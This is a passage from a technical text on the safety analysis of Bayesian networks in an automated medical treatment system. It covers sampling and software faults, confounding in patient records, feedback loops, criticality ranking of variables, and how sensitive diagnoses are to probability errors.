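More samples help less if they are not independent. Gibbs sampling, a common method, starts from one combination of values and changes one variable at a time. A clot in the lung and air trapped around the lung can each make a patient collapse suddenly. For simplicity, this example assumes that each condition affects one patient in 1,000 and always causes a collapse, and that nothing else does. Once a patient collapses, each condition has a probability of about 50%.

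To switch from the clot to the trapped air, the sampler has to go through the combination in which the patient has both, which it reaches only about once in 1,000 passes. If it starts with the clot and stops after 500 passes, there is about a 60% chance that it never leaves that diagnosis, and the program then reports the clot as certain. The estimate looks steady, so watching it settle would not reveal the problem, but starting several runs from different diagnoses probably would. The mistake matters because doctors treat a clot with drugs that prevent clotting, while trapped air may need an urgent drain.

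### Faults in the inference software

Bugs that crash a program are relatively easy to find, but inference software also has bugs that produce believable numbers. Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, studied three widely used programs for probabilistic modelling: Edward, Pyro and Stan. They went through 856 code changes and found 118 that fixed faults specific to probabilistic inference:

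| Type of fault | Number | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or accuracy | 35 | Plausible but inaccurate answers |
| Data dimensions or boundary values | 38 | Crashes or invalid numbers |
| General numerical faults | 19 | Inaccurate answers or invalid numbers |
| Programming language or translation | 26 | Failed builds, crashes or wrong answers |

The accuracy faults included formulas with missing terms and code that counted certain values twice. Another fault made different runs of the same program give widely different results.

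Dutta and colleagues then wrote a tool that generates small statistical models, runs them in several programs and compares the answers. In one test, every output value was seven times the input, so the estimated multiplier should have been about 7. Three programs gave roughly that, but Stan gave a value close to 1. The tool found 67 new bugs, and developers accepted fixes for 51 of them. These counts do not measure how often a user would get a wrong answer. The tested programs handle much more complicated models than ALARM, mostly by approximation. Their record may therefore overstate the danger for a small network that uses exact inference.

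Simpler Bayesian network software has had faults too. A user of OpenMarkov reported one in its pruning step, which runs before the calculation and removes variables that cannot affect the answer. The user had entered an observation that the patient had tuberculosis or cancer in an example network for lung disease, and the program removed the tuberculosis variable with a probability of 0.5362. It should always have kept the variable, because with that observation, information about tuberculosis also changes the probability of cancer. The same query could therefore use the right network on one run and the wrong one on the next. The developers later fixed the fault.

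In July 2025, a new version of bnlearn (2025), a Python package for learning Bayesian networks, fixed a bug that kept probability tables from changing after they were first set up. A fault like this could stop a safety correction from taking effect. For example, a hospital might correct a table that overstates how many of its patients have hypovolemia, but the software would keep using the old table while staff believed they had solved the problem.

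None of these reports describes an injured patient, but they show why ordinary use may not expose a fault. *Testing MCMC code* (2014), a tutorial on sampling software, points out that many machine-learning algorithms still work fairly well with bugs in them, so nobody notices. Some faults come to light only when a result is mathematically impossible. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) describes a method that calculates a lower and an upper bound for the same quantity. In tests of a language called WebPPL, the upper bound was well below the lower one, which led the researchers to a subtle bug in how WebPPL generated random numbers.

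Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) tried to automate such checks in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*. They turned advice from a statistics textbook into 17 tests and tried them on 59 models. One test generates artificial data from known values and checks whether the program can recover those values. They also tried mutation testing, in which a tool plants small coding errors to see whether a test suite catches them. The standard planted errors did not match the faults that their statistical tests are meant to detect, so a developer could catch every planted error and still have a faulty model.

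Running two unrelated inference programs on every patient's data would catch some faults in either program, but not a wrong probability table, because both programs would load the same table and give the same wrong answer.

### Wrong thresholds and wrong units

A correct posterior can still lead to the wrong action if someone enters the threshold incorrectly. Suppose the threshold for adrenaline should be 0.02 and a developer types 0.2. ALARM's probability of anaphylaxis never rises above 0.032, so the system will never give adrenaline. The software does not crash, the pump passes every mechanical test, and on most days the system appears to behave correctly because most patients do not have anaphylaxis.

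Swapping benefit and harm in the threshold formula has the same effect. If treatment does 50 times as much good as harm, the swap raises the threshold from 2% to 98%.

Unit errors can occur at either end of the system. At the pump, if staff enter a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, as 154, and the software reads it as kilograms, an adrenaline infusion that should run at 7 micrograms a minute runs at 15.4. At the sensor, software that mistakes kilopascals for millimetres of mercury will enter "low" for every patient, and the network will accept it because "low" is a valid category.

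Douthwaite recalls that NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mix-up over units. He adds that Bayesian networks often tolerate such input errors fairly well, which makes them harder to find. A network with a dozen good readings may give sensible answers for most patients even when another reading is always wrong. The error then shows only in patients whose diagnosis depends on that reading.

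### When one cause disables several safeguards

An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. Engineers also look for common causes, which can make several parts fail together, including backups. In the AMTS, one such cause is the data-collection process that three of the four networks share. Douthwaite suggests that staff under stress might take less care with measurements, or that the ward might change its procedures. The diagnoses could then gradually become less accurate without any sign of a software fault.

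Suppose the ward starts taking routine measurements just after patients receive pain relief, when their heart rate and blood pressure are usually lower. Each value is correct when recorded, so a check for impossible readings finds nothing. But networks built on the old routine now receive reassuring values for patients who may deteriorate within an hour. Data from before installation can cause shared errors too if the networks all learned from records of patients whom doctors had already treated.

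A small amount of sharing can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Say that each of the two alert networks misses 1% of emergencies. If their failures are independent, both miss the same emergency once in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each network's misses come from a cause that affects both, the chance of a double miss is

0.10 × 0.01 + (0.90 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000. The second network is still worth having, but the pair fails about eleven times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

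The alert networks may share an inference program as well as data, in which case one bug can affect both. Douthwaite's FMEA also lists an error in the diagnosis network as a possible cause of a missed alert, separately from errors in the two alert networks. If the diagnosis network alone can stop an alert, having two alert networks does not protect against its errors. A single error in it could then cause the device to withhold adrenaline from a patient in anaphylactic shock and also fail to call anyone.

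Shared causes also make the "negligible" rating for a wrong display doubtful. The rating is reasonable if the rest of the system works, because the display gives no drugs. But if the same bad data reach both the display and the diagnosis network, a nurse who checks the screen will see reassuring information while the device is withholding treatment.

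## What goes wrong when a network learns from treated patients?

Hospital records describe patients whom doctors have already treated, and doctors often choose a treatment for reasons that also affect the outcome. A Bayesian network that learns its probabilities from such records can make accurate predictions and still recommend the wrong drug. Douthwaite assumes that the AMTS's networks learned from complete patient records, but complete records do not remove this problem.

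### Predicting an outcome and predicting a drug's effect

B, the net benefit in the treatment threshold, compares what would happen to the same patient with and without the drug, but a patient's record can show only one of these outcomes. The obvious substitute is to compare patients who received the drug with patients who did not.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with PREDICT, a model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model gives a risk of 11%. If the user changes the entry to "no medication", the risk falls to 8%. Anyone who mistook this difference for the drug's effect would stop the medication. The difference probably arises because many patients on the drug had a history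 of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model leaves out.

Both figures may be good predictions for the groups they describe, but it is a mistake to treat them as two possible futures for one woman. In Pearl's notation, P(outcome | drug) is the probability of the outcome among patients who received the drug, while P(outcome | do(drug)) is the probability of the outcome if someone gave the drug to everybody.

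Kyrimi and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. A high reading is evidence of fever, but not if someone produced it by rubbing the thermometer. To calculate the effect of an action, a program deletes the arrows that point into the variable that the action sets, and then runs inference. The answer is right only if the remaining arrows are causal. Most of the papers in their review used networks only to reason from observations, which is enough for diagnosis, but an influence diagram that ranks treatments needs a causal network.

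### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Confounding by indication occurs when a patient's condition affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The following numbers are invented, for 1,000 patients in shock:

| Shock | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | yes | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe | no | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild | yes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild | no | 400 | 40 | 10% |

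The death rate is lower with the drug in both severity groups. But if a developer leaves out severity and counts all the patients together, the death rate is 33% with the drug (165 of 500 patients) and 18% without it (90 of 500). The drug appears to nearly double the death rate because 80% of the treated patients had severe shock, compared with 20% of the untreated patients.

The correction is to calculate the death rate as if the whole population had received the drug, and then as if nobody had. Half of all the patients had severe shock, so:

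with the drug: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%

without the drug: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 30%

The drug prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. In general, if severity is the only confounder,

P(death | do(drug)) = sum over severities s of P(death | drug, s) × P(s)

The misleading comparison weights each severity by P(s | drug), its share among the treated patients, instead of by P(s).

Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, tried this kind of correction on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They studied albumin, a blood protein that doctors sometimes add to the usual salt solutions for patients with sepsis. The 3,559 of 18,421 patients who received it were sicker, and 80% of them needed drugs to support their blood pressure, compared with 42% of the others. Randomised trials had found no clear effect of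 albumin on deaths. Adjusting only for social and demographic factors left a sizeable bias, as did leaving out the laboratory and other biological measurements. Adjusting for a fuller set of factors brought the estimate close to the trial results.

The researchers already knew those results, so they could tell which adjustments had worked. A developer studying a drug without trials could not check this.

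### When adjustment fails

Adjustment can fail even if the records include severity. Suppose staff in the invented example misjudged one patient in five, recording severe shock as mild or mild shock as severe. Adjusting for the recorded severity then gives a death rate of about 30% with the drug and 21% without it, so the drug still looks harmful.

It also fails if doctors gave the drug to every patient with severe shock. The table would then have no untreated patients in that group, so no formula could recover their death rate from the records.

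Adjusting for too many variables can be as bad as adjusting for too few. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of over 17 million British adults in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, and adjusting for it hid part of smoking's harm. The study's researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but French policy-makers almost excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

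Some developers use data only from patients who had the treatment. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a last resort, uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes after ECMO. All 58 used only patients who had received it, yet 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model can estimate how many patients survive with ECMO, but not how many of them would have survived without it.

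### The same records can support opposite conclusions

An algorithm that learns the arrows from data may still leave the developer with these choices, because several structures can fit the same records equally well, as the flu and fever example showed.

Suppose the records give the date staff assessed each patient's shock, but not whether that was before or after they gave the drug. If they assessed it before, severity influenced the choice of treatment, and the arrow runs from severity to drug. The drug then prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients, as above. If they assessed it afterwards, the drug itself may have made the shock severe, and the arrow runs from drug to severity. In that case, with no other confounder, the crude comparison is correct, and the drug causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients.

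Writing S for severity, D for the drug and Y for death, the two networks define these joint distributions:

P(S) × P(D | S) × P(Y | S, D)

P(D) × P(S | D) × P(Y | S, D)

The first two factors multiply to the same value in both lines, so both networks reproduce every number in the table. We could tell which network is correct from the time of the assessment, or by asking a clinician who knows how the ward works.

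Data can show which way some arrows should point. In the small network from the first section, hypovolemia and left ventricular failure are unrelated until the stroke volume is known, and reversing the arrows would generally not produce that pattern. Even then, inferring the direction requires assuming that no unrecorded factor links the variables. A network can therefore diagnose well with arrows that would be dangerous to use for choosing a treatment.

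### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

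Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

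The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns they might contain. They chose logistic regression instead, where a person could see and change the weight for asthma. No patient was harmed. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason.

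In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers such a model good for a health insurer, who needs to predict what will happen under existing care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

A Bayesian network can make the same error when it learns probabilities by counting cases. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma. It sent 980 to intensive care, of whom 49 died, and 20 home, of whom 5 died. If the network has an arrow from asthma to death but no variable for intensive care, it learns a death rate of 5.4% for these patients. With that variable added, it learns a rate of 5% in intensive care and 25% at home. But the second figure, which matters most for the decision, comes from only 20 patients, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Doctors probably sent home the patients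 who looked healthiest, so the death rate might have been higher than 25% if the others had been sent home too.

Deleting the arrow from asthma to death would remove the false reassurance, but an expert or another study would still have to estimate the risk for patients with asthma who stay at home.

### Tests that doctors order because they are worried

Doctors also choose what to measure. In the pneumonia data, patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a common kidney test, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who seemed healthy. For heart rate, 91% of the entries were zero, meaning staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal.

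The previous section recommended entering nothing when a sensor fails. But when a person decides whether to measure, a missing value is evidence about the patient. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward will deteriorate, and doctors order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900. Before any result arrives, patients with an order have a 31% risk of deteriorating (80 / 260), compared with about 3% for patients without one (20 / 740).

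A network can use this pattern to predict better, but the pattern depends on doctors' judgement about whom to test. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, a network with the old table will give all 1,000 patients a risk of 31% before their results come back, although the true average is still 10%. An automatic monitor has a similar effect when it replaces measurements that nurses used to take only when they were concerned.

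### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients even if it still predicts well after a hospital starts using it. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival, then gives radiotherapy only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

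To see what happens to the model's accuracy, take 100 patients with each type of tumour and some invented survival rates:

| Tumour | Survive before the model | Survive after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

The model ranks patients with slow-growing tumours as more likely to survive. Its predictions contribute to 20 additional deaths, which widen the survival gap between these patients and the others and raise the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

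A calibration check would reveal the problem here, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, using it has not changed outcomes. Either the hospital treats patients as it did before, or it has changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

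Poor calibration does not prove harm, though. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off, even though its predictions had led to effective treatment.

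The proofs assume one yes-or-no patient feature, an unchanging mix of patients, and a treatment that the hospital previously gave to everyone or to no one. In simulations of this simple setting, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The results show that a good AUC after installation cannot rule out such harm, but they do not show how often it occurs in practice, because intensive-care doctors already vary treatment from patient to patient.

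### When practice changes

Medical practice also changes for reasons unrelated to a model. Suppose 10% of patients on a ward have sepsis, and blood pressure is low in 80% of them and in 10% of the others. A normal reading then reduces the probability of sepsis to 2.4%. If staff later start giving noradrenaline earlier, so that only 40% of septic patients have low blood pressure, the probability after a normal reading is 6.9%, but the old network still gives 2.4%. This gradual loss of accuracy is called drift. A new device can also cause it, for example if its readings are slightly lower and move some patients from "normal" to "low".

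When developers update the tables with recent records, those records include the effects of the system's own decisions. In an example by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so the patient does not get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model, and the predicted survival for similar patients drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but developers cannot learn this from the new records because none of these patients received it.

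A system that both diagnoses and treats can corrupt its records in another way. With the 2% threshold from the previous section, a self-updating version of the AMTS would give adrenaline to 3,068 out of 10,000 patients because of low vascular resistance, though only 98 of them have anaphylaxis. Blood pressure may also rise in the other 2,970, and staff may take the improvement as confirmation of the diagnosis. If they record anaphylaxis in one in ten of those 2,970 patients, the records gain 297 false cases.

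Among the 3,068 patients with low resistance, 395 now have a recorded diagnosis of anaphylaxis, so the update raises the probability of anaphylaxis given low resistance from 3.2% to 12.9%. A hospital with a threshold of 9% would never have given adrenaline under the original tables, but would now give it to every patient with low resistance. Further updates would not correct the mistake, because the system would keep creating the same kind of false case.

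*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that the system's earlier decisions have influenced. This weakens the feedback loop but also discards data, and may leave nothing to learn from for a patient group that the system always treats. Freezing the network, as Douthwaite does, avoids the loop but leaves it exposed to drift.

### Remedies and their limits

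Expert knowledge can rule out structures that data cannot. A clinician can say which measurements come before treatment, why doctors choose a drug and which variables the drug changes. But experts also forget things, such as the arrow from anaphylaxis to airway pressure that is missing from ALARM.

Randomised trials solve the problem more directly. If chance decides who gets the drug, severe cases are about equally common in both groups, and a simple comparison estimates the drug's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that trials are often too small for individual predictions and have strict entry criteria, so their results may not apply to a typical patient in intensive care. Hospitals would also refuse to run some trials, such as one that randomly withheld adrenaline from patients in anaphylactic shock.

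Without a trial, researchers can emulate one from records. They describe the trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start. They then select and analyse the records to match. According to *Bringing credibility to observational research in critical care*, observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy protected against heart disease and statins against cancer, but randomised trials did not confirm either effect. Once researchers specified the target trial, the observational results agreed with the randomised ones.

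The choice of when follow-up starts can greatly change a treatment's estimated benefit. If a study counts patients as treated when they receive albumin at any time in their first three days, everyone in that group has survived long enough to receive it. Most patients who die on the first day are counted as untreated, so albumin seems to save lives. When Doutreligne and colleagues allowed more time for treatment to start, albumin looked markedly more effective. Emulation can prevent this error, known as immortal time bias, but it cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded.

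Researchers can at least calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be. In the invented shock example, the adjusted death rate was 30% without the drug and 22.5% with it, a ratio of 1.33. A standard formula, the E-value, gives

1.33 + √(1.33 × 0.33) ≈ 2

An unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if it doubled the risk of death and was twice as common among untreated patients as among treated ones. Severity had a much stronger influence in the same example, with a death rate at least five times as high in severe cases. A developer should therefore hesitate to put the 7.5-point benefit into a utility table, although the calculation cannot show whether such a factor exists.

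Monitoring after installation has to cover treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. A rise in deaths among patients from whom the system withholds a drug would be a warning sign that might not show up in the AUC. But other changes in the hospital over the same months could also affect outcomes, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to give the model to a random selection of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

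For a system like the AMTS, the hospital would also need a way to confirm diagnoses that does not depend on how patients respond to the drug. For anaphylaxis, it could measure tryptase, an enzyme whose blood level often rises during a reaction. The test misses some cases and its result comes too late to guide the first dose, but it would keep many of the false cases out of the data for the network's next update.

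## Which parts of the network need the most scrutiny?

A mistake in one of ALARM's 509 probabilities could lead the system to withhold adrenaline from a dying patient, while a mistake in another might hardly change any diagnosis. To decide which parts of a system need the most scrutiny, Douthwaite ranks them by criticality, which combines how much a part contributes to a hazardous function with how severe the harm could be. He ranks whole networks first, then the variables inside them.

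### Ranking whole networks

Each network gets the FMEA severity rating of the worst failure it can contribute to. The AMTS's diagnosis network is rated catastrophic because it can cause the system to withhold adrenaline.

The engineer then gives the network an authority category from 0 to 4, according to how directly it controls the function. This depends partly on whether the system has an outside check, meaning information from outside the network that can confirm or contradict its output, such as a sensor reading, an operator's input or a fixed limit. A matrix combines authority with severity to give a criticality level, where 0 is the most critical:

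| Authority category | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: acts without an outside check | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1: acts alone, with an outside check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2: acts jointly with other networks, with an outside check | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: only advises | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: plays no part in safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The diagnosis network has authority 0 and catastrophic severity, which puts it at level 0. Douthwaite gives the two alert networks authority 2 and hazardous severity, so they get level 1. The data fusion network only informs staff, and its worst failure has negligible severity, so it gets level 4.

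### Passing criticality on to the variables

The anaphylaxis variable is critical because it triggers a drug. Its posterior depends on other variables, so an error in one of those can be just as harmful. Douthwaite looks for these variables with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a network's output changes when something else in the network changes. He enters a value for one variable at a time and measures how much this reduces the uncertainty about each of the others.

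The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(X) = −sum over states x of P(x) × log₂ P(x)

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally probable. If H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after someone observes Y, then the influence of Y on X is

U(X | Y) = (H(X) − H(X | Y)) / H(X)

A score of 0 means that observing Y leaves X as uncertain as before, and a score of 1 means that it removes all uncertainty about X.

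For example, ALARM has a variable for whether the patient has a relevant medical history, which is true for 90% of patients with left ventricular failure and 1% of the others. Left ventricular failure has a prior probability of 5%, which gives an entropy of 0.286 bits. Learning the history reduces the entropy to 0.081 bits on average, so the influence score is (0.286 − 0.081) / 0.286, or about 0.72.

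Scores above 0.8 fall in influence category 0, and the category number rises by one for each 0.2 drop in score, up to category 4 for scores below 0.2. Douthwaite combines this category with the severity of the diagnosis, using the same matrix as before except for one cell that looks like a misprint. A variable that no safety function uses directly starts at level 4, then takes the most critical level that results from its influence on any diagnosis.

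The analysis moved patient history from level 4 to level 2 and wedge pressure from level 4 to level 0. Doctors measure wedge pressure with a catheter in an artery of the lung to estimate the pressure on the left side of the heart.

Wedge pressure deserves a closer look. In Douthwaite's copy of ALARM, a high wedge pressure raises the probability of hypovolemia from 20% to 79%, and a low one raises the probability of left ventricular failure from 5% to 40%. Doctors would expect the opposite, because blood backs up behind a failing heart and raises the pressure, while fluid loss lowers it. The mistake seems to be in the table for the volume of blood in the heart before each beat, which determines the wedge pressure. A heart specialist reading the tables would probably notice it. The influence score cannot reveal it, because swapping the labels "low" and "high" leaves the score unchanged.

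The level for patient history is harder to explain. Douthwaite reports category 3 and level 2, but a score of 0.72 belongs in category 1, which gives level 0 when severity is catastrophic. By the same formula, wedge pressure scores only about 0.5 for either heart failure or hypovolemia, which gives level 1, so history should rank above it.

He says he keeps the highest score across a variable's states instead of the usual average, but does not define the score for a single state. If that score is the drop in entropy when someone enters the state, both variables score above 0.8 and reach level 0. History does not end up at level 2 on either reading, so a developer should recalculate the levels before relying on them.

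### What each level requires

For each network or variable, Douthwaite lists up to 17 objectives: four each on its structure, its probabilities and its definition, and five on its behaviour. One of them requires developers to "establish and justify" the accuracy of the probabilities. The number falls with criticality:

| Level | Objectives | Example variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Anaphylaxis |
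| 1 | 13 | None given |
| 2 | 9 | Patient history |
| 3 | 5 | Lung ventilation |
| 4 | 1 | Disconnected breathing tube |

As criticality decreases, the most detailed objectives are dropped first. The aviation standard DO-178C similarly sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical software that still affects safety.

The workload grows quickly with the number of variables. Douthwaite wrote more than 200 objectives for part of the AMTS, not including those for each variable in the diagnosis network. He estimates that a network with over 1,000 variables could need more than 10,000 objectives.

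He prefers an alternative in which developers address all 17 objectives for every part but provide stronger safety evidence for the more critical ones. An expert's opinion might be enough for a variable at level 4, while a variable at level 0 would need statistical analysis or a proof. This way, developers have to consider every part at least briefly. If a design change later makes a variable more critical, they can build on the safety evidence they already have.

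### Ratings that look too low

Douthwaite's rule gives a diagnosis the severity of the worst failure it can contribute to. He rates the variable for insufficient anaesthesia as minor, which is the rating for withholding morphine. But a false diagnosis of insufficient anaesthesia leads to unneeded morphine, which his FMEA rates as hazardous. Correcting the rating moves the variable from level 2 to level 0 and increases its objectives from 9 to 17. Any variable that influences it could also need a stricter level.

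He rates a disconnected breathing tube as negligible and unrelated to safety, but a patient who depends on a ventilator can die within minutes of a disconnection. The AMTS gives no drug for a disconnection, but it gives none for a clot in the lung either, and he rates that as catastrophic. The diagnosis network can also contribute to a missed alert.

The two alert networks have a similar problem. Douthwaite puts them in authority category 2 because they back each other up, but his definition of that category requires a check from outside the whole group of networks, and he does not name one. Without it, both networks belong in category 0, which raises them from level 1 to level 0. The requirement makes sense because bad data can mislead both networks at once.

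A developer can also move a network to a less strict level without improving it. If a network with catastrophic severity controls a drug directly, it is at level 0. If its advice takes effect only when a doctor acts on it, the network moves to level 2 and has to meet 9 objectives instead of 17. This assumes that doctors will catch many of its errors, which the developer would have to show separately.

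The influence score can understate a node's importance. All of ALARM's information about anaphylaxis comes through vascular resistance, yet the averaged formula gives resistance an influence of only 0.19 on anaphylaxis. That is just below the cut-off for "negligible", so resistance would stay at level 4 with a single objective. One reason is that entropy measures how uncertain a diagnosis is, not whether its probability has crossed a treatment threshold. Low resistance raises the probability of anaphylaxis from 1% to 3.2%, which makes the diagnosis more uncertain but would also trigger adrenaline if the treatment threshold were 2%.

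Douthwaite also acknowledges that his analysis enters only one finding at a time. Hypovolemia and left ventricular failure therefore have an influence score of zero on each other, even though in the first section's example, confirming heart failure after a low stroke volume cut the probability of hypovolemia from 58% to 21%. He calls the analysis a "first-order approximation" and would accept a more thorough method in its place.

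### How many patients does one probability need?

A probability estimated from patient records is uncertain because another group of patients would have given a slightly different figure. Douthwaite uses the Wilson interval to calculate a plausible range for the true value. If a proportion p of n patients have some feature, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 3.29 for 99.9%. He suggests requiring more confidence for more critical variables. In his example, 33 of 50 patients have the feature, so the estimate is 66%, and the network can tolerate any true value between 50% and 81%:

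| Level | Confidence | Plausible range | Within 50–81%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 58–73% | yes |
| 3 | 90% | 54–76% | yes |
| 2 | 95% | 52–78% | yes |
| 1 | 99% | 48–80% | no |
| 0 | 99.9% | 43–83% | no |

Fifty patients are enough for a variable at level 2. If a later analysis moved the variable to level 0, the developer would need more. With the same proportion, the lower end of the 99.9% interval reaches 50% when

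0.66 − 0.50 = 3.29 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / n)

which gives about 106 patients. The upper end is already below 81% by then. All 106 patients have to belong to the same row of the probability table. If the row describes patients with left ventricular failure, who make up 5% of the unit, the hospital needs records of about 2,100 patients to find them.

The example shows the procedure but does not establish that ALARM is safe. Douthwaite applies it to patient history, whose table contains 90% and 1% but not 66%. He took the tolerated range from a published example about another network and says it would be inaccurate for ALARM. He also uses the range to argue that errors in history would not affect the diagnosis of insufficient anaesthesia. In his copy of ALARM, those two variables are unrelated until someone enters a finding such as blood pressure, so the relevant range would depend on the other findings.

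A Wilson interval also reflects only chance variation. If doctors' treatment decisions have biased the records, more records of the same kind will give a narrower interval around the wrong number.

### How far can a wrong number move a diagnosis?

A developer can calculate the tolerated range for a given network. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) describes realistic cases where small differences in a network's probabilities have a large effect on its results, contrary to common belief. It also proves limits on how large the effect can be.

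One of these limits uses odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. If someone changes one probability in a two-state variable's table and the odds for that entry change by a factor of k, the odds of any diagnosis change by at most a factor of k. This holds regardless of the rest of the network and the findings entered.

To see why, call the original probability q and the new, higher one r. The probability of having both the diagnosis and the findings is a sum of terms, each containing q, 1 − q or neither. Replacing q with r multiplies this sum by at most r/q and at least (1 − r)/(1 − q). The same limits apply to the probability of having the findings without the diagnosis. The odds of the diagnosis are the first sum divided by the second, so they can change by at most

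(r/q) / ((1 − r)/(1 − q))

which is the factor by which the odds of q changed.

Changing a probability from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, but changing it from 50% to 51% multiplies them by only 1.04. Errors near 0% or 100% can therefore be much more serious than errors of the same size near 50%.

With the printed numbers in the patient history table, a positive history raises the probability of left ventricular failure from 5% to 83%. If the 90% for patients with heart failure came from 50 records, its 95% interval would run from 79% to 96%, and the posterior would vary only between 81% and 83%. If the 1% for patients without heart failure came from 100 records, its interval would run from 0.2% to 5.4%, and the posterior would fall from 96% to 47% across that range. A single criticality level for the whole variable would hide that the 1% needs far more care than the 90%.

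The same reasoning can show how accurate a number has to be for a particular treatment decision. ALARM's highest probability of anaphylaxis is 3.2%, and lowering it to a treatment threshold of 2% means dividing the odds by about 1.6. An error in a single table entry for a two-state variable can therefore reverse the decision only if it changes that entry's odds by at least this factor.

By the formula, the system should give adrenaline only if the prior probability of anaphylaxis is above 0.62%. If the network uses a prior of 1% but anaphylaxis affects only 0.6% of the hospital's patients, the system will give adrenaline when it should not. A hospital that observed a rate of 1% would need data on about 1,650 patients for the 95% interval to exclude 0.62%. With 1,000 patients, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

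Several probabilities can also be wrong at once. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) extends the analysis to simultaneous changes, in one table or several. Given a result the network should produce, the method finds the changes that would produce it while disturbing the network least.

Calculating how far a number would have to change to produce a different result can help with debugging. Suppose a specialist says that a patient with low vascular resistance has at least a 50% probability of anaphylaxis. To get that result from ALARM by changing one number, the developer would have to raise the prior probability of anaphylaxis from 1% to 23%, or lower the proportion of patients without anaphylaxis who have low resistance from 30% to about 1%. Neither change is believable, which suggests that the numbers are not the main problem. The specialist is probably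 using findings that ALARM leaves out, such as a rash.

### Experiments with imprecise numbers

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, uses sensitivity analysis to work out when experts' rough probabilities are good enough and when more precision may be needed. Other researchers have tested this by deliberately making a network's numbers worse. (The experiments with random errors date from the 1990s. The later years in the citations belong to online copies.)

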